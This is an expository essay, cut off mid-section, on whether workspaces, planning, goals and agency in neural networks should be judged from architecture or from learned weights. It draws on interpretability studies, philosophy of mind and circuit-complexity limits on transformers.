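# Architecture or Learned Computation: Where to Look When Attributing Workspaces, Planning, Goals and Agency to Neural Networks

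## What is fixed before training and what training adds

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Engineers choose this arrangement, called the architecture, before training starts. Training then adjusts the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that those operations multiply and add, until the network does well on its examples. People who ask whether such a network has a workspace, makes plans, pursues goals or counts as an agent can examine its architecture or its learned computation, meaning what it computes with its trained weights. These two approaches sometimes give different answers.

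Two networks can have the same architecture and still compute different things. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes two networks of the same shape, one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and the other on KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters. A language model examined the weights of each network and answered the same question about them. It described the first as a CIFAR-10 classifier and the second as a classifier that handled grayscale strokes. Because the architecture and the question were the same, only the weights could account for the different answers.

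Networks with the same design and behaviour can also differ in how they produce that behaviour. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and five models of the same architecture that were trained identically except for the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The models completed sentences that mention two people and then repeat the name of the one who gives something away, so the correct next word is the other person's name. All six models were right between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent of the time. He and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of attention heads (components that copy information between words) that carried the answer. They replaced the outputs of a few heads with those from a second prompt, in which the other name was repeated, and checked whether the model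 switched to the second prompt's answer. To make it switch more than 95 per cent of the time, they had to replace the outputs of two heads in some of the five models and three in others. In one model, this number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy held steady.

Some of that variation comes from the choice of threshold. At 90 per cent, all five models need at least two heads, and only GPT-2 small needs three. But He and colleagues also found variation at the lower threshold, in 30 small recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward). All 30 had learned to track perfectly whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Two hidden units carried the answer in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

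### The two levels, and what belongs to neither

A neural network's architecture is the types of layer it has, their number, width and connections, and the rules by which each layer turns its inputs into outputs. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Thoughts on Architecture*, traces the word from buildings through computers to theories of the mind and finds the same idea in all three, a fixed framework that allows and limits a space of variations. A system is then an architecture plus a particular set of variations, as a house is walls plus furniture and a computer is an instruction set plus programs and data.

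Rosenbloom also points out that the division repeats. A program is a variation relative to the computer, but while it runs unchanged it is a fixed framework for its data. The same repetition causes some confusion about neural networks. Weights vary during training and then, in most deployed models, stay fixed while the inputs vary, so one could call a finished model an architecture and its prompts the variations. In the dispute over workspaces and agency, "architecture" has to have the narrower meaning of the design before training, because otherwise it would include everything the network learned and would no longer separate design from learning.

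A network's weights stay the same from one input to the next, while its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for each input. The learned computation is the whole pattern by which the weights turn inputs into activations and activations into outputs.

A language model in use also has a prompt and often a scaffold, neither of which is part of the architecture or the weights. The prompt is the text the model receives, and it changes only the model's activations. The scaffold is ordinary software around the model that gives it memory, tools and repeated turns. If a scaffold saves a to-do list to a file and pastes it into every new prompt, the whole system keeps a plan from hour to hour, but the list is stored in the file, not in the weights.

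In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of how trained networks compute), Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Many architectures can approximate practically any function, so in principle a network could solve a task by any algorithm. In practice, its design makes some algorithms more likely than others. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) cites work on memory for arbitrary sequences in which plain recurrent networks learned to hold items in separate slots, while those with an added external memory learned something closer to path integration, the way an animal tracks its position by adding up its movements.

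### A forward pass through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass, and it produces a score for every token that might come next. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

In the forward pass, the network first looks up each token in a learned table to get its embedding, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers in a small model and many thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it.

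A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, the only components that move information between positions. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and each earlier one, then divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth learned matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that a head performs two separable operations. The queries and keys determine where information comes from, and the values and fourth matrix determine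 what gets copied and in what form.

The numbers that sum to one are usually called attention weights, which is misleading because they are activations that the network computes anew for each input. Only the matrices used to compute them are weights in the sense of parameters learned in training.

The second part of the layer is a feedforward network, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by one matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length, and adds the result to the stream.

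Since every part only adds, the stream at any point is a running sum. For a network with $L$ layers,

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\Big), \qquad h'_k = h_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}).$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $h_k$ is the stream after layer $k$, and $h'_k$ is the stream halfway through that layer, after attention but before the MLP. The formula, like Barez and colleagues' version, leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Finally, the network multiplies $h_L$ by one more learned matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, to get the scores for the next token.

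Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The architecture fixes the formula, including its order of operations and number of terms, but what each term contributes on a given input depends on the weights.

### The same design with nothing in it

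If someone sets every weight inside the layers to zero and leaves the embedding and unembedding alone, the design does not change. Each head still compares queries with keys, but all the comparisons come out equal, so it spreads its attention evenly over the current position and all earlier ones. The values are also zero, so their average is zero and the head adds nothing. The MLPs add nothing either, so $h_L$ equals $h_0$ and the scores depend only on the current token.

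As a made-up example, suppose the stream has two dimensions and the token "bank" has the embedding (2, 1). The unembedding scores "account" by the first number and "erosion" by the second. The blank network gives "account" 2 and "erosion" 1, whether the text began with a loan or a river. Now suppose one head has weights that make it find "river" earlier in the text and add the vector (0, 3) at the current position. The stream becomes (2, 4), so "erosion" scores 4 and "account" scores 2. Both networks have the same attention heads and the same shared stream, so a test based only on the design would have to give them the same result.

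The blank network does the same job as what Elhage and colleagues call a zero-layer transformer, which is the embedding followed by the unembedding. Such a model can at most learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Full-sized transformers also contain this direct path, but training mostly puts this knowledge elsewhere. *Bigram Subnetworks*, a study of trained language models, reports that the parameters needed for this basic kind of prediction make up less than 0.2 per cent of the total and sit mainly in the first layer's MLP.

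### Features, circuits and four tools

A list of a billion weights explains very little, so researchers describe the learned computation in larger units. Many neurons, each of which is one entry in an activation vector, respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have turned to features, which are directions in a network's activations that stand for a property or concept, such as "this text is in French". A concept need not correspond to a single direction, and Barez and colleagues define a feature more broadly, as any geometric structure in the activations that both predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on how the network handles it.

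A circuit is a set of components or features, and the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. Induction heads are the best-known example, and they form during training rather than being designed into the architecture. If "Alpha Romeo" appeared earlier in a text and "Alpha" appears again, the circuit raises the score of "Romeo" as the next token. One head marks each position with the token just before it. A head in a later layer attends to a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token at that position into the prediction.

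Barez and colleagues distinguish two ways of looking for circuits. One is to search for the smallest set of heads and MLPs that can perform a whole task, as He and colleagues did with the names. The other is to trace how features influence one another on the way to the output for a single prompt. The results are not interchangeable, because knowing which heads are sufficient for a task doesn't necessarily show what passed between them on a given prompt.

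Four tools do most of the work in such studies.

- Probing trains a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, to read a property off the activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, though the network may make no use of it.
- Ablation removes a component or a feature, for instance by setting its output to zero, and measures what the network can no longer do.
- Activation patching runs the network on two inputs and copies chosen activations from one run into the other. If the output changes to match the donor run, those activations carried the relevant difference.
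- Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracts it, while the network is running, and observes whether the behaviour shifts accordingly.

The last three intervene on the network, so unlike a probe alone, they give evidence about causes, though each can mislead.

### What the attributed properties mean

The idea of a workspace in these debates comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in 1988 and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later developed into a theory of the brain. It holds that the mind contains many specialised processes working in parallel, and that information becomes consciously accessible when a limited shared channel broadcasts it to all of them. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) turned the theory into four increasingly demanding conditions to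 check for in a machine.

1. **Modules.** The system has several specialised subsystems that can work in parallel.
2. **A limited-capacity bottleneck.** The workspace holds less than the modules feeding it can hold between them, so some attention mechanism has to select what gets in.
3. **Global broadcast.** Whatever is in the workspace is available to every module, including those that process the system's inputs.
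4. **State-dependent selection.** What enters the workspace depends on the system's current state as well as on new input, so that the system can call on one module after another in the course of a complex task.

Butlin and colleagues illustrate the fourth condition with someone planning a dinner party, who looks in the fridge, remembers past meals, imagines how a dish would taste and weighs up the options, all under the control of one objective. A system in which information only runs forward, from input modules through a narrow workspace to output modules, can satisfy the first two conditions but not the third, which requires information to flow back to the input modules.

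Butlin and colleagues wrote these conditions as indicators of consciousness, but the conditions describe functions, so one can ask whether a network performs them without deciding whether it experiences anything. The bottleneck and the broadcast seem to be facts about wiring. But a designer need not have given the modules their functions before training, and the fourth condition requires suitable training as well as suitable connections. Butlin and colleagues also allow that a system might learn such features without having them built in, and they name interpretability as a way to find out. This leaves open how to describe a network that behaves as if it had a workspace but lacks the expected wiring. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 interpretability study, uses the functional properties of a workspace as its test and treats the architectural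 ones as a separate matter. Whether an ordinary transformer meets the four conditions is disputed.

Planning, goals and agency have no equally standard checklist, so each needs a working definition. A network plans when it represents a possible later output or outcome and that representation helps determine what it does now. An outcome is a system's goal when the system selects its outputs because they bring that outcome closer. Butlin and colleagues define an agent as a system that pursues goals through interaction with an environment. Interaction means that the system's outputs affect its later inputs, which excludes some capable networks, such as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet labels each picture it receives, and the label does not affect which picture comes next.

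## The arguments for judging by architecture and for judging by learned computation

People who judge a network by its design usually start from something the design leaves out. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A mental capacity requires a certain organisation, such as feedback loops or a shared workspace.
2. A network's design settles whether the network has that organisation.
3. This network's design does not provide it.
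4. So the network lacks the capacity, whatever its training.

In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) collected the best-known instances. He asked anyone who denies that language models are conscious to name a feature X that the models lack, and then to show that a system without X is probably not conscious. One can check the first step without the second, which concerns experience. Chalmers discussed six candidates for X: biology, senses and a body, models of the world and of oneself, recurrent processing (feedback loops within the system), a global workspace, and unified agency (stable goals and beliefs of one's own). He thought the arguments from recurrence, workspace and agency were the strongest.

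The argument for judging by architecture works well for recurrence. Each layer in a transformer uses the output of earlier layers, and training cannot add a connection from a later layer back to an earlier one. The only loop runs through the model's output, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. Chalmers counted this as a limited form of recurrence.

The argument for judging by architecture works poorly for unified agency. Chalmers compared language models to chameleons that take on many personas, but his proposed remedies included fine-tuning a model on one person's text and training one from scratch on such text. Both change the weights and can leave the architecture unchanged, so the architecture does not determine whether a model lacks unified agency.

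On world models, Chalmers argued against the architecture-first conclusion. He held that a network trained to predict text could model more than text, which critics had denied. Natural selection favors only fitness, he argued, yet it produced sight and flight because these helped organisms survive and reproduce. Similarly, a model of the New York subway would help a network predict conversations about the subway. He considered it an empirical question whether current networks contain such models. He cited Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello and found evidence that it kept an internal model of the 64 squares and used it to choose moves.

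This reply is one version of the argument for judging by learned computation, which in general form is:

1. Planning, pursuing a goal and broadcasting information are functions, so a system has these capacities if it performs those functions.
2. Which functions a network performs depends on its weights.
3. The same design can support many functions, given different weights.
4. So anyone who wants to know whether a network has a capacity has to examine the trained network.

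The conclusion is a little too strong. Some architectures can't compute certain functions, whatever their weights, so architecture alone can sometimes show that a network lacks a capacity. It can't show that a network has one, because the blank transformer described earlier has the full architecture but doesn't use context.

Most of the real conflict is therefore over negative claims, and it depends on what "organisation" means. If it means a pattern of wiring, an engineer's diagram shows whether a network has it, but someone still has to prove that the capacity needs that wiring. If it means a pattern of function, the capacity's need for it is easy to accept, but training might produce that function on different wiring, so the diagram can't show whether the network lacks it. The architecture-first argument looks strongest when its defenders unknowingly use the word in both senses.

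### Functional architecture and the program it runs

Allen Newell, who helped develop both computer architecture and theories of cognition, modelled the mind on a computer in which knowledge and skills are the parts that vary. Rosenbloom reports that Newell defined an architecture as a symbol system, a form of universal computation. By this definition, an architecture is a general-purpose machine, and what it does at a given time depends heavily on the knowledge it holds.

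In his 1998 essay *What is Cognitive Science?*, Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished architecture from knowledge more sharply. He wrote that a computer's functional architecture consists of its basic operations and its ways of encoding, storing and retrieving information. To show why behaviour alone does not reveal this architecture, he imagined a box that emits electrical pulses. A double spike normally comes before a single one, but the order reverses after a certain longer pattern. One could build a model that reproduces this behaviour perfectly and still know nothing about the box, which is sending English words in Morse code. The double spike is "i", the single spike is "e", the longer pattern is "c", and the regularity comes from a spelling rule. The regularity disappears if someone gives the box German words to send, even though its wiring has not changed.

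Pylyshyn turned this into a test called cognitive penetrability. A regularity comes from what the system represents if it changes in a sensible way when the system gets different information, and probably comes from the architecture if no information changes it. Stephen Kosslyn had found that people who imagine a memorised map take longer to move their attention between places that are further apart, and many researchers concluded that mental images have spatial extent. Pylyshyn used the test to challenge this conclusion. He and his colleagues asked people to imagine a light going out at one place while another came on elsewhere. The distance between the places no longer affected how long people took, so the original delay seems to have come from how they understood the task.

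Pylyshyn's test gives a mixed answer on whether a trained network's weights belong to this functional architecture or to the program that runs on it. A language model writing English will also tend to put "i" before "e", and a prompt that asks for German removes the regularity without changing any weights. By the test, the regularity comes from what the model represents on that occasion. But the model's knowledge of both spelling systems is in its weights, which makes them look like stored knowledge. Jerry Fodor and Pylyshyn took that view in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), describing the weights as a network's only form of memory.

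Other things in the weights look more like basic operations. Induction heads, for instance, copy names, code and nonsense alike. If no prompt could stop a network from doing this, the operation would count as architecture under Pylyshyn's test, even though training produced it. He allowed for this, since he thought that much of our cognitive capacity is probably innate but that maturation and practice might supply some of it.

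The weights therefore contain both knowledge and functional architecture, so Pylyshyn's term does not mean the same as the design before training. If someone argues that a mind needs a certain functional architecture, a diagram of a transformer is not enough to show that a trained network lacks it, because the network may have learned part of its functional architecture.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn against neural networks

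In a 1988 paper, Fodor and Pylyshyn used the general design of neural networks, then called connectionist systems, to argue that such networks lack a capacity that people have. Anyone who can think that the girl loves John can also think that John loves the girl. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity, and explained it by saying that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that recombine. They argued that classical symbol systems have this structure and connectionist systems do not, so the mind is not a connectionist system at the level of thought. They allowed that a network might implement a classical system, but the network would then matter only as the underlying machinery.

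Their main example was a network with one unit for each concept. Such a network activates the same units for both sentences about John and the girl, so it cannot distinguish them. Paul Smolensky answered with a way to store structure in activations. His paper *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* describes this method, the tensor product representation, which multiplies a vector for each item by a vector for its role and adds up the results.

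A small example shows how this works. Let the girl be $g=(1,0)$ and John be $j=(0,1)$. Adding the two vectors gives (1, 1) whoever loves whom. Now let the role of lover be $a=(1,0)$ and the role of loved one be $b=(0,1)$. With all of these as column vectors,

$$g a^{\top}+j b^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad j a^{\top}+g b^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix on the left represents "the girl loves John" and the one on the right represents "John loves the girl". Multiplying either matrix by $a$ recovers the lover, so later parts of a network can use the stored structure. With longer vectors, no single unit has to represent John or the role of lover.

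Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, found a simpler fault in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Everyone in the debate, including the two of them, accepted that a network can implement a Turing machine and that a Turing machine can handle recombinable parts. Their argument made no exception for such networks, so if it worked, it would rule them out too. It must therefore contain an error. Chalmers located the error in the step from networks with one unit per concept to networks in general. In a distributed network, the pattern for "John" can change with John's place in the sentence. He added that this flexibility allows structured representation but does not guarantee it, and that the first generation of networks did not exploit it in the right way. The general design therefore did not settle whether a network represented structure.

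Klein (2025) makes a more careful argument of the same type in *What do Language Models Model?*, an archived draft whose general argument he still defends. He holds that human language use depends on formats with more structure than an ordered list, such as graphs, and that transformers support lists at best. His evidence is mainly what stays constant under the operations that a transformer's design allows on its residual stream. He does not argue from the fact that a transformer only does linear algebra. Klein notes that critics could dismiss brains as sloshing chemicals in the same way, since any computation sounds trivial when described at a low enough level.

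Klein also points out that programmers build graphs out of simpler formats by adding the right operations. Smolensky's method does something similar with vectors. Klein's conclusion about transformers therefore holds only if no weights could supply those operations, and showing this would require a formal proof of a limit on what the architecture can compute.

### The unfolding argument

Recurrence suited the architecture-first argument better than anything else on Chalmers's list. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued against theories of consciousness that require recurrence. One is recurrent processing theory, whose central requirement is feedback between brain areas. Another is integrated information theory, which measures how far a system's parts constrain one another and scores a purely feedforward system at zero.

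*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2026) summarises what Doerig and colleagues called the unfolding argument. The argument relies on the universal approximation theorem, by which a feedforward network can approximate the input-output function of any recurrent network as closely as desired. It is easiest to follow for a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps.

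1. At each step, the network combines its last state $h_{t-1}$ with a new input $x_t$, so that $h_t=f(Wh_{t-1}+Ux_t)$. The loop consists in using the same units again for the next step.
2. Now build a second network with a separate copy of those units for each step, each passing its result to the next copy. For three steps, it computes
$$h_3=f\big(Wf(Wf(Wh_0+Ux_1)+Ux_2)+Ux_3\big).$$
It gives exactly the same output, and information in it only runs forward.
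3. Researchers test a theory of consciousness by comparing its predictions with what subjects report or do. The two networks report and do the same things.
4. A theory that requires recurrence counts the first network as conscious, or at least possibly so, and the second as not conscious.
5. The reports that fit the theory for the first network therefore contradict it for the second. If defenders of the theory dismiss the second network's reports, they need some reason to trust identical reports from the first.

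A recurrent network can track whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. If it reads the bits 1, 0, 1, its state is "odd" after the first bit, "odd" after the second and "even" after the third. In the unfolded version, the first copy passes "odd" to the second, which passes "odd" to the third, which outputs "even". Loops still have a practical advantage, because the recurrent network can read a fourth bit and the unfolded one has no copy left to read it.

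Defenders of physical recurrence can accept the construction and deny that equal behaviour implies equal experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a long report on how to assess consciousness in AI, explains that neurons in lower and higher visual areas of the brain constrain each other at the same moment, while in the unfolded network influence runs only one way. If experience depends on physical causes of this kind, the two networks could differ in experience even though they behave the same way. This position is consistent, but no report from either network could confirm it, so its support has to come from elsewhere.

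In a different reply, Hoel cites O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues, who observed that a feedforward network with fixed weights cannot replace a recurrent network that keeps changing its connections as it learns. Brains keep changing their connections, so the unfolding argument may not apply to them.

Hoel generalises the argument and applies it to language models. A theory predicts experience from a system's inner workings, while researchers infer experience from behaviour. Suppose someone replaces the system with another that behaves identically, such as a lookup table or the shortest program that computes the same function. If the theory's prediction changes, it no longer matches the inference from behaviour, and Hoel counts the theory as falsified. If the prediction never changes under any replacement, it depends on behaviour alone, so no behavioural test could refute it, and Hoel calls the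 theory trivial.

The argument applies easily to a language model with frozen weights, because such a model is a fixed function from text to scores. Hoel concludes that no falsifiable and non-trivial theory could count the model as conscious, and therefore that it isn't. He exempts systems that keep learning. The lookup table in this argument is purely theoretical, since even ten-token prompts with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need about $10^{47}$ rows.

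Hoel's dilemma depends on behaviour being the only independent evidence, which is at least arguable for experience but false for functions. He mentions that different sorting methods, such as bubble sort and merge sort, put a list in the same order by different steps. We can still test whether a program uses merge sort by looking at its steps, and we can test for planning or broadcasting in a network in the same way. A lookup table might give all the same answers as the network, but it has no intermediate activations for an experimenter to patch.

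The step-by-step copy matches the recurrent network more closely than the lookup table does. Each state that the recurrent network passes through appears at a successive layer of the copy, so patching the copy's second layer has the same effect as patching the recurrent network after its second step. The unfolding argument therefore considerably weakens the case for requiring recurrence in functional claims, because a network with enough layers can do whatever another network does by looping a fixed number of times. The argument does not undermine that requirement for tasks of unlimited length, or for theories on which the physical loop itself matters.

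### Five levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing any system that processes information: the function it computes (computational), the algorithm it uses (algorithmic), and its physical form (implementational). Bubble sort and merge sort compute the same function with different algorithms, while the same program running on two kinds of chip differs only at the implementational level. Chandaria and colleagues treat each level as a coarser description of the one below it, grouping together everything that differs only in detail. They then divide the implementational level into three, because theories of consciousness disagree about how much physical detail matters.

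| Level | What the description covers | Who treats it as decisive for consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Behavioural | Inputs and outputs | Analytic behaviourists |
| 2. Computational functional | The algorithm, apart from any hardware | Computational functionalists |
| 3. Intrinsic causal structure | How physical components constrain one another | Supporters of integrated information theory |
| 4. Organismic | The functional organisation of a whole organism | Organismic functionalists |
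| 5. Organism and environment | The organism together with its surroundings | Supporters of enactive and related theories |

The names can mislead, since Marr's computational level corresponds to level 1 and his algorithmic level to level 2.

A network's design is not one of the five levels. Two networks with the same design but different weights can give different outputs, so they can differ even at level 1. Claims about workspaces and planning belong mostly to level 2. At that level, Chandaria and colleagues assess current language models against seven indicators: information integration, recursivity, a world model, a self-model, competition for attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and a model of one's own modelling.

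Their first assessment relies largely on the design. Information in a transformer runs forward in a single pass, and they write that the system then resets completely and keeps only the text it has produced. Attention handles all tokens in parallel, so they see no real competition for a limited resource. A model's written reasoning comes from the same kind of forward pass as its other text, so they see no separate monitor that checks it. They conclude that, on purely architectural grounds, such systems show at best superficial or partial signs of the indicators, and that the shortcomings are structural.

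Before going through the indicators, however, they warn that a system's functional organisation "cannot simply be read off its feedforward form", and afterwards they revise several of their verdicts. One reason is the J-space, a set of representations in trained models that behaves in some ways like a workspace. Another is a study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who measured how much information a model's attention heads carry jointly that no single head carries. In trained models, the middle layers were rich in such information, and disabling them did disproportionate damage. Networks with the same design lacked this information-rich core before training, so a verdict based on design alone would be wrong about either the trained or the untrained networks.

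The evidence on metacognition has the same form. Lindsey added the direction for a known concept to models' activations, and some models could detect that something was there and name it, though not reliably. According to Chandaria and colleagues, later work found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, lack this ability, and that it appears, with the architecture unchanged, after further training on people's preferences between answers.

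The statement that the system resets between passes also needs a qualification, which Chandaria and colleagues supply themselves when they discuss how models track emotional context. Attention can retrieve representations that the model computed at earlier positions. These add no information to the text, since the model could recompute them from it, but they let later steps use earlier results as well as the words themselves, so "reset" is a poor description of the computation.

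These revisions stop at level 2. At level 3, Chandaria and colleagues look at the hardware, where ordinary processors move data to and from memory on a fixed schedule. The transistors that carry out one attention head do not constrain those that carry out another, however closely the two heads depend on each other in the algorithm. They think neuromorphic chips, which combine memory and processing in the same components, would be more likely to have the required structure. A claim at this level therefore needs evidence about the chip, which the network's design and weights cannot provide.

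## What the architecture can settle by itself

As the blank transformer example showed, we can't tell from an architecture alone that a network has a capacity. We can sometimes tell that it lacks one, or that the capacity is limited, but such claims are hard to prove because they have to hold for every set of weights. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that to prove no fast algorithms exist for a large family of search problems, someone would have to show, among much else, that every possible set of neural network weights fails.

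### Limits that follow from the wiring

Klein notes that a single operation, masking, keeps each position from attending to later ones, and that some transformers, such as BERT, leave it out. In a masked model, the vectors for "She walked to the bank" are the same whether the text continues "to fish" or "to borrow money". If a user pastes in a contract and then asks about it, the model processes the contract without any information from the question. Positions in the question can attend to the contract, but the model can't revise the contract's vectors. Masking only blocks information from the actual later words, so an earlier position can still hold a prediction of them computed from the text so far.

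The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a network can take in one pass, because there is no loop inside the pass. If each step of a calculation needs the previous result, all the steps have to fit into the available layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer text adds positions working in parallel but no more sequential steps.

A model with fixed weights also has limited memory, because it begins each new text with no activations from the last one. The system needs a store, such as a file in the scaffold, to carry anything from one conversation to the next, so this limit depends on deployment as well as architecture.

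### Two classes of problem

Complexity theorists compare networks with circuits of logic gates to find out which tasks the limit on serial steps rules out. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, or roughly how many gates have to work one after another. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) briefly defines the two relevant classes.

- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same however long the input is. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input, but each gate can read any number of inputs, and some gates can check whether most of their inputs are 1.
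- **NC¹** contains the problems that circuits can solve with two-input gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Each time the input doubles, the circuit may use a fixed number of extra steps.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that one forward pass of a transformer falls within TC⁰, which is contained in NC¹. The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that, for a text of $n$ tokens, the network stores its numbers with about $\log n$ bits of precision, up to a constant factor.

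*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows that the embedding, the attention mechanism, the activation block and the output stage are each computable in TC⁰. Chaining a fixed number of these parts keeps the depth fixed. The precision assumption does not seem to be a serious weakness, because *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to levels of precision far beyond anything practical. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* attributes the limit to the same parallel design that makes transformers fast to train. Other designs that scale up in the same way will probably have similar limits.

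Some problems in NC¹ are "complete", meaning they are as hard as any problem in the class. David Barrington showed in 1989 that one of them is computing the combined effect of a list of rearrangements of five objects. If a transformer of fixed depth and limited precision could do this for lists of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to be different, but this hasn't been proved.

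*TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, still listed the question as open on 10 August 2026. The known lower bounds are very weak. A threshold circuit of depth $d$ needs about $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ wires, where $c$ is roughly 2.41, to tell whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. At depth 3 that is about $n^{1.07}$, hardly more than one wire per input bit. Proving a bound of the same form for an NC¹-complete problem, for every $c$ above 1, would show that the classes differ.

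AI systems have since proved several lower bounds that people had sought for decades. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a related separation for circuits that add and multiply. Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, so TC⁰ versus NC¹ appears to remain open, though it may be settled soon. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, took these results as a sign that even a proof of P ≠ NP is near, but Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime.

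One version of the limit on transformers doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. If the number of bits used to store each number stays fixed as the text grows, as it does in practice, one pass falls within a smaller class of circuits called AC⁰, which has no majority gates. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits can't determine whether the number of 1s is odd or even for strings of every length. Tracking rearrangements includes that task, because if every instruction is either "do nothing" or "swap the first two objects", the objects end up where they started only if the number of swaps is even.

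### Tracking a list of swaps

Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE, and the instructions are to swap the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 2 again. The order becomes BACDE, BCADE, BCEDA and finally CBEDA. Someone who follows the instructions in order needs one step for each swap.

A network can save steps by merging neighbouring instructions. It combines the first with the second and the third with the fourth at the same time, then combines the two results. Eight instructions take three rounds of merging, and 1,024 take ten. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so a transformer whose depth grew at that rate could handle lists of any length. Merrill and Sabharwal studied such log-depth transformers in 2025. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed number of rounds, so this method fails on long enough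 lists, much as a recurrent network unfolded into a fixed number of copies does.

He, Fan and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of this task. They used the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, so a random guess is right 1.67 per cent of the time. During training they gave the networks the correct running result at every position. Two-layer networks could track about the first 8 instructions in a single pass, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. Longer lists did not change these figures much.

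He, Fan and colleagues treat these figures as the most steps that one pass can perform, but they may partly reflect what the networks learned in training. If each layer merged items in pairs, two layers would cover 4 instructions, four would cover 16 and eight would cover 256. The eight-layer network did worse than this, but the smaller networks did better, so their layers must have merged more than two items at a time.

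In their theory, the best possible accuracy for one pass on very long lists is almost exactly 1.67 per cent, the same as guessing. This figure also depends on the assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, because an unconditional proof that no TC⁰ circuit could beat guessing would also prove that the two classes differ.

### Writing the steps out

The limit changes when the model writes down each arrangement as it goes. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, which only has to apply one more instruction to the latest arrangement. If the model writes a hundred results, it gets a hundred passes in sequence. The small transformers that learned to do this were right every time on lists of up to 128 instructions.

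He, Fan and colleagues let these models write out their results, then replaced those results with filler, random tokens or a fixed template just before the answer. Accuracy fell to between 1.48 and 1.88 per cent, which is chance level. Filler gives a model more positions to compute with, but it can't carry a result from one pass to the next because its content is fixed in advance. A fixed number of extra passes doesn't remove the limit either, even if the model carries hidden vectors forward instead of words, because the number of passes needed grows with the length of the list.

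The same intervention on larger models gives weaker evidence about architecture. Replacing the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model, with filler lowered its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, by 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning made little difference, because the model could still find the one that stated the answer. The drop shows that this model relied on its written reasoning, but the same architecture with different weights might need less of it, since nobody knows how well the best possible single pass would do on these problems.

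### How much can happen in one pass

The limit for lists of unlimited length doesn't give a figure for any particular model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates such a figure for Google's Gemma 3 models. Opaque serial depth is the longest sequence of operations a model can perform without passing through something people can read, such as a written token. Multiplying two numbers counts as one operation. Adding $n$ numbers counts as about $\log_2 n$, because a circuit can add them in pairs.

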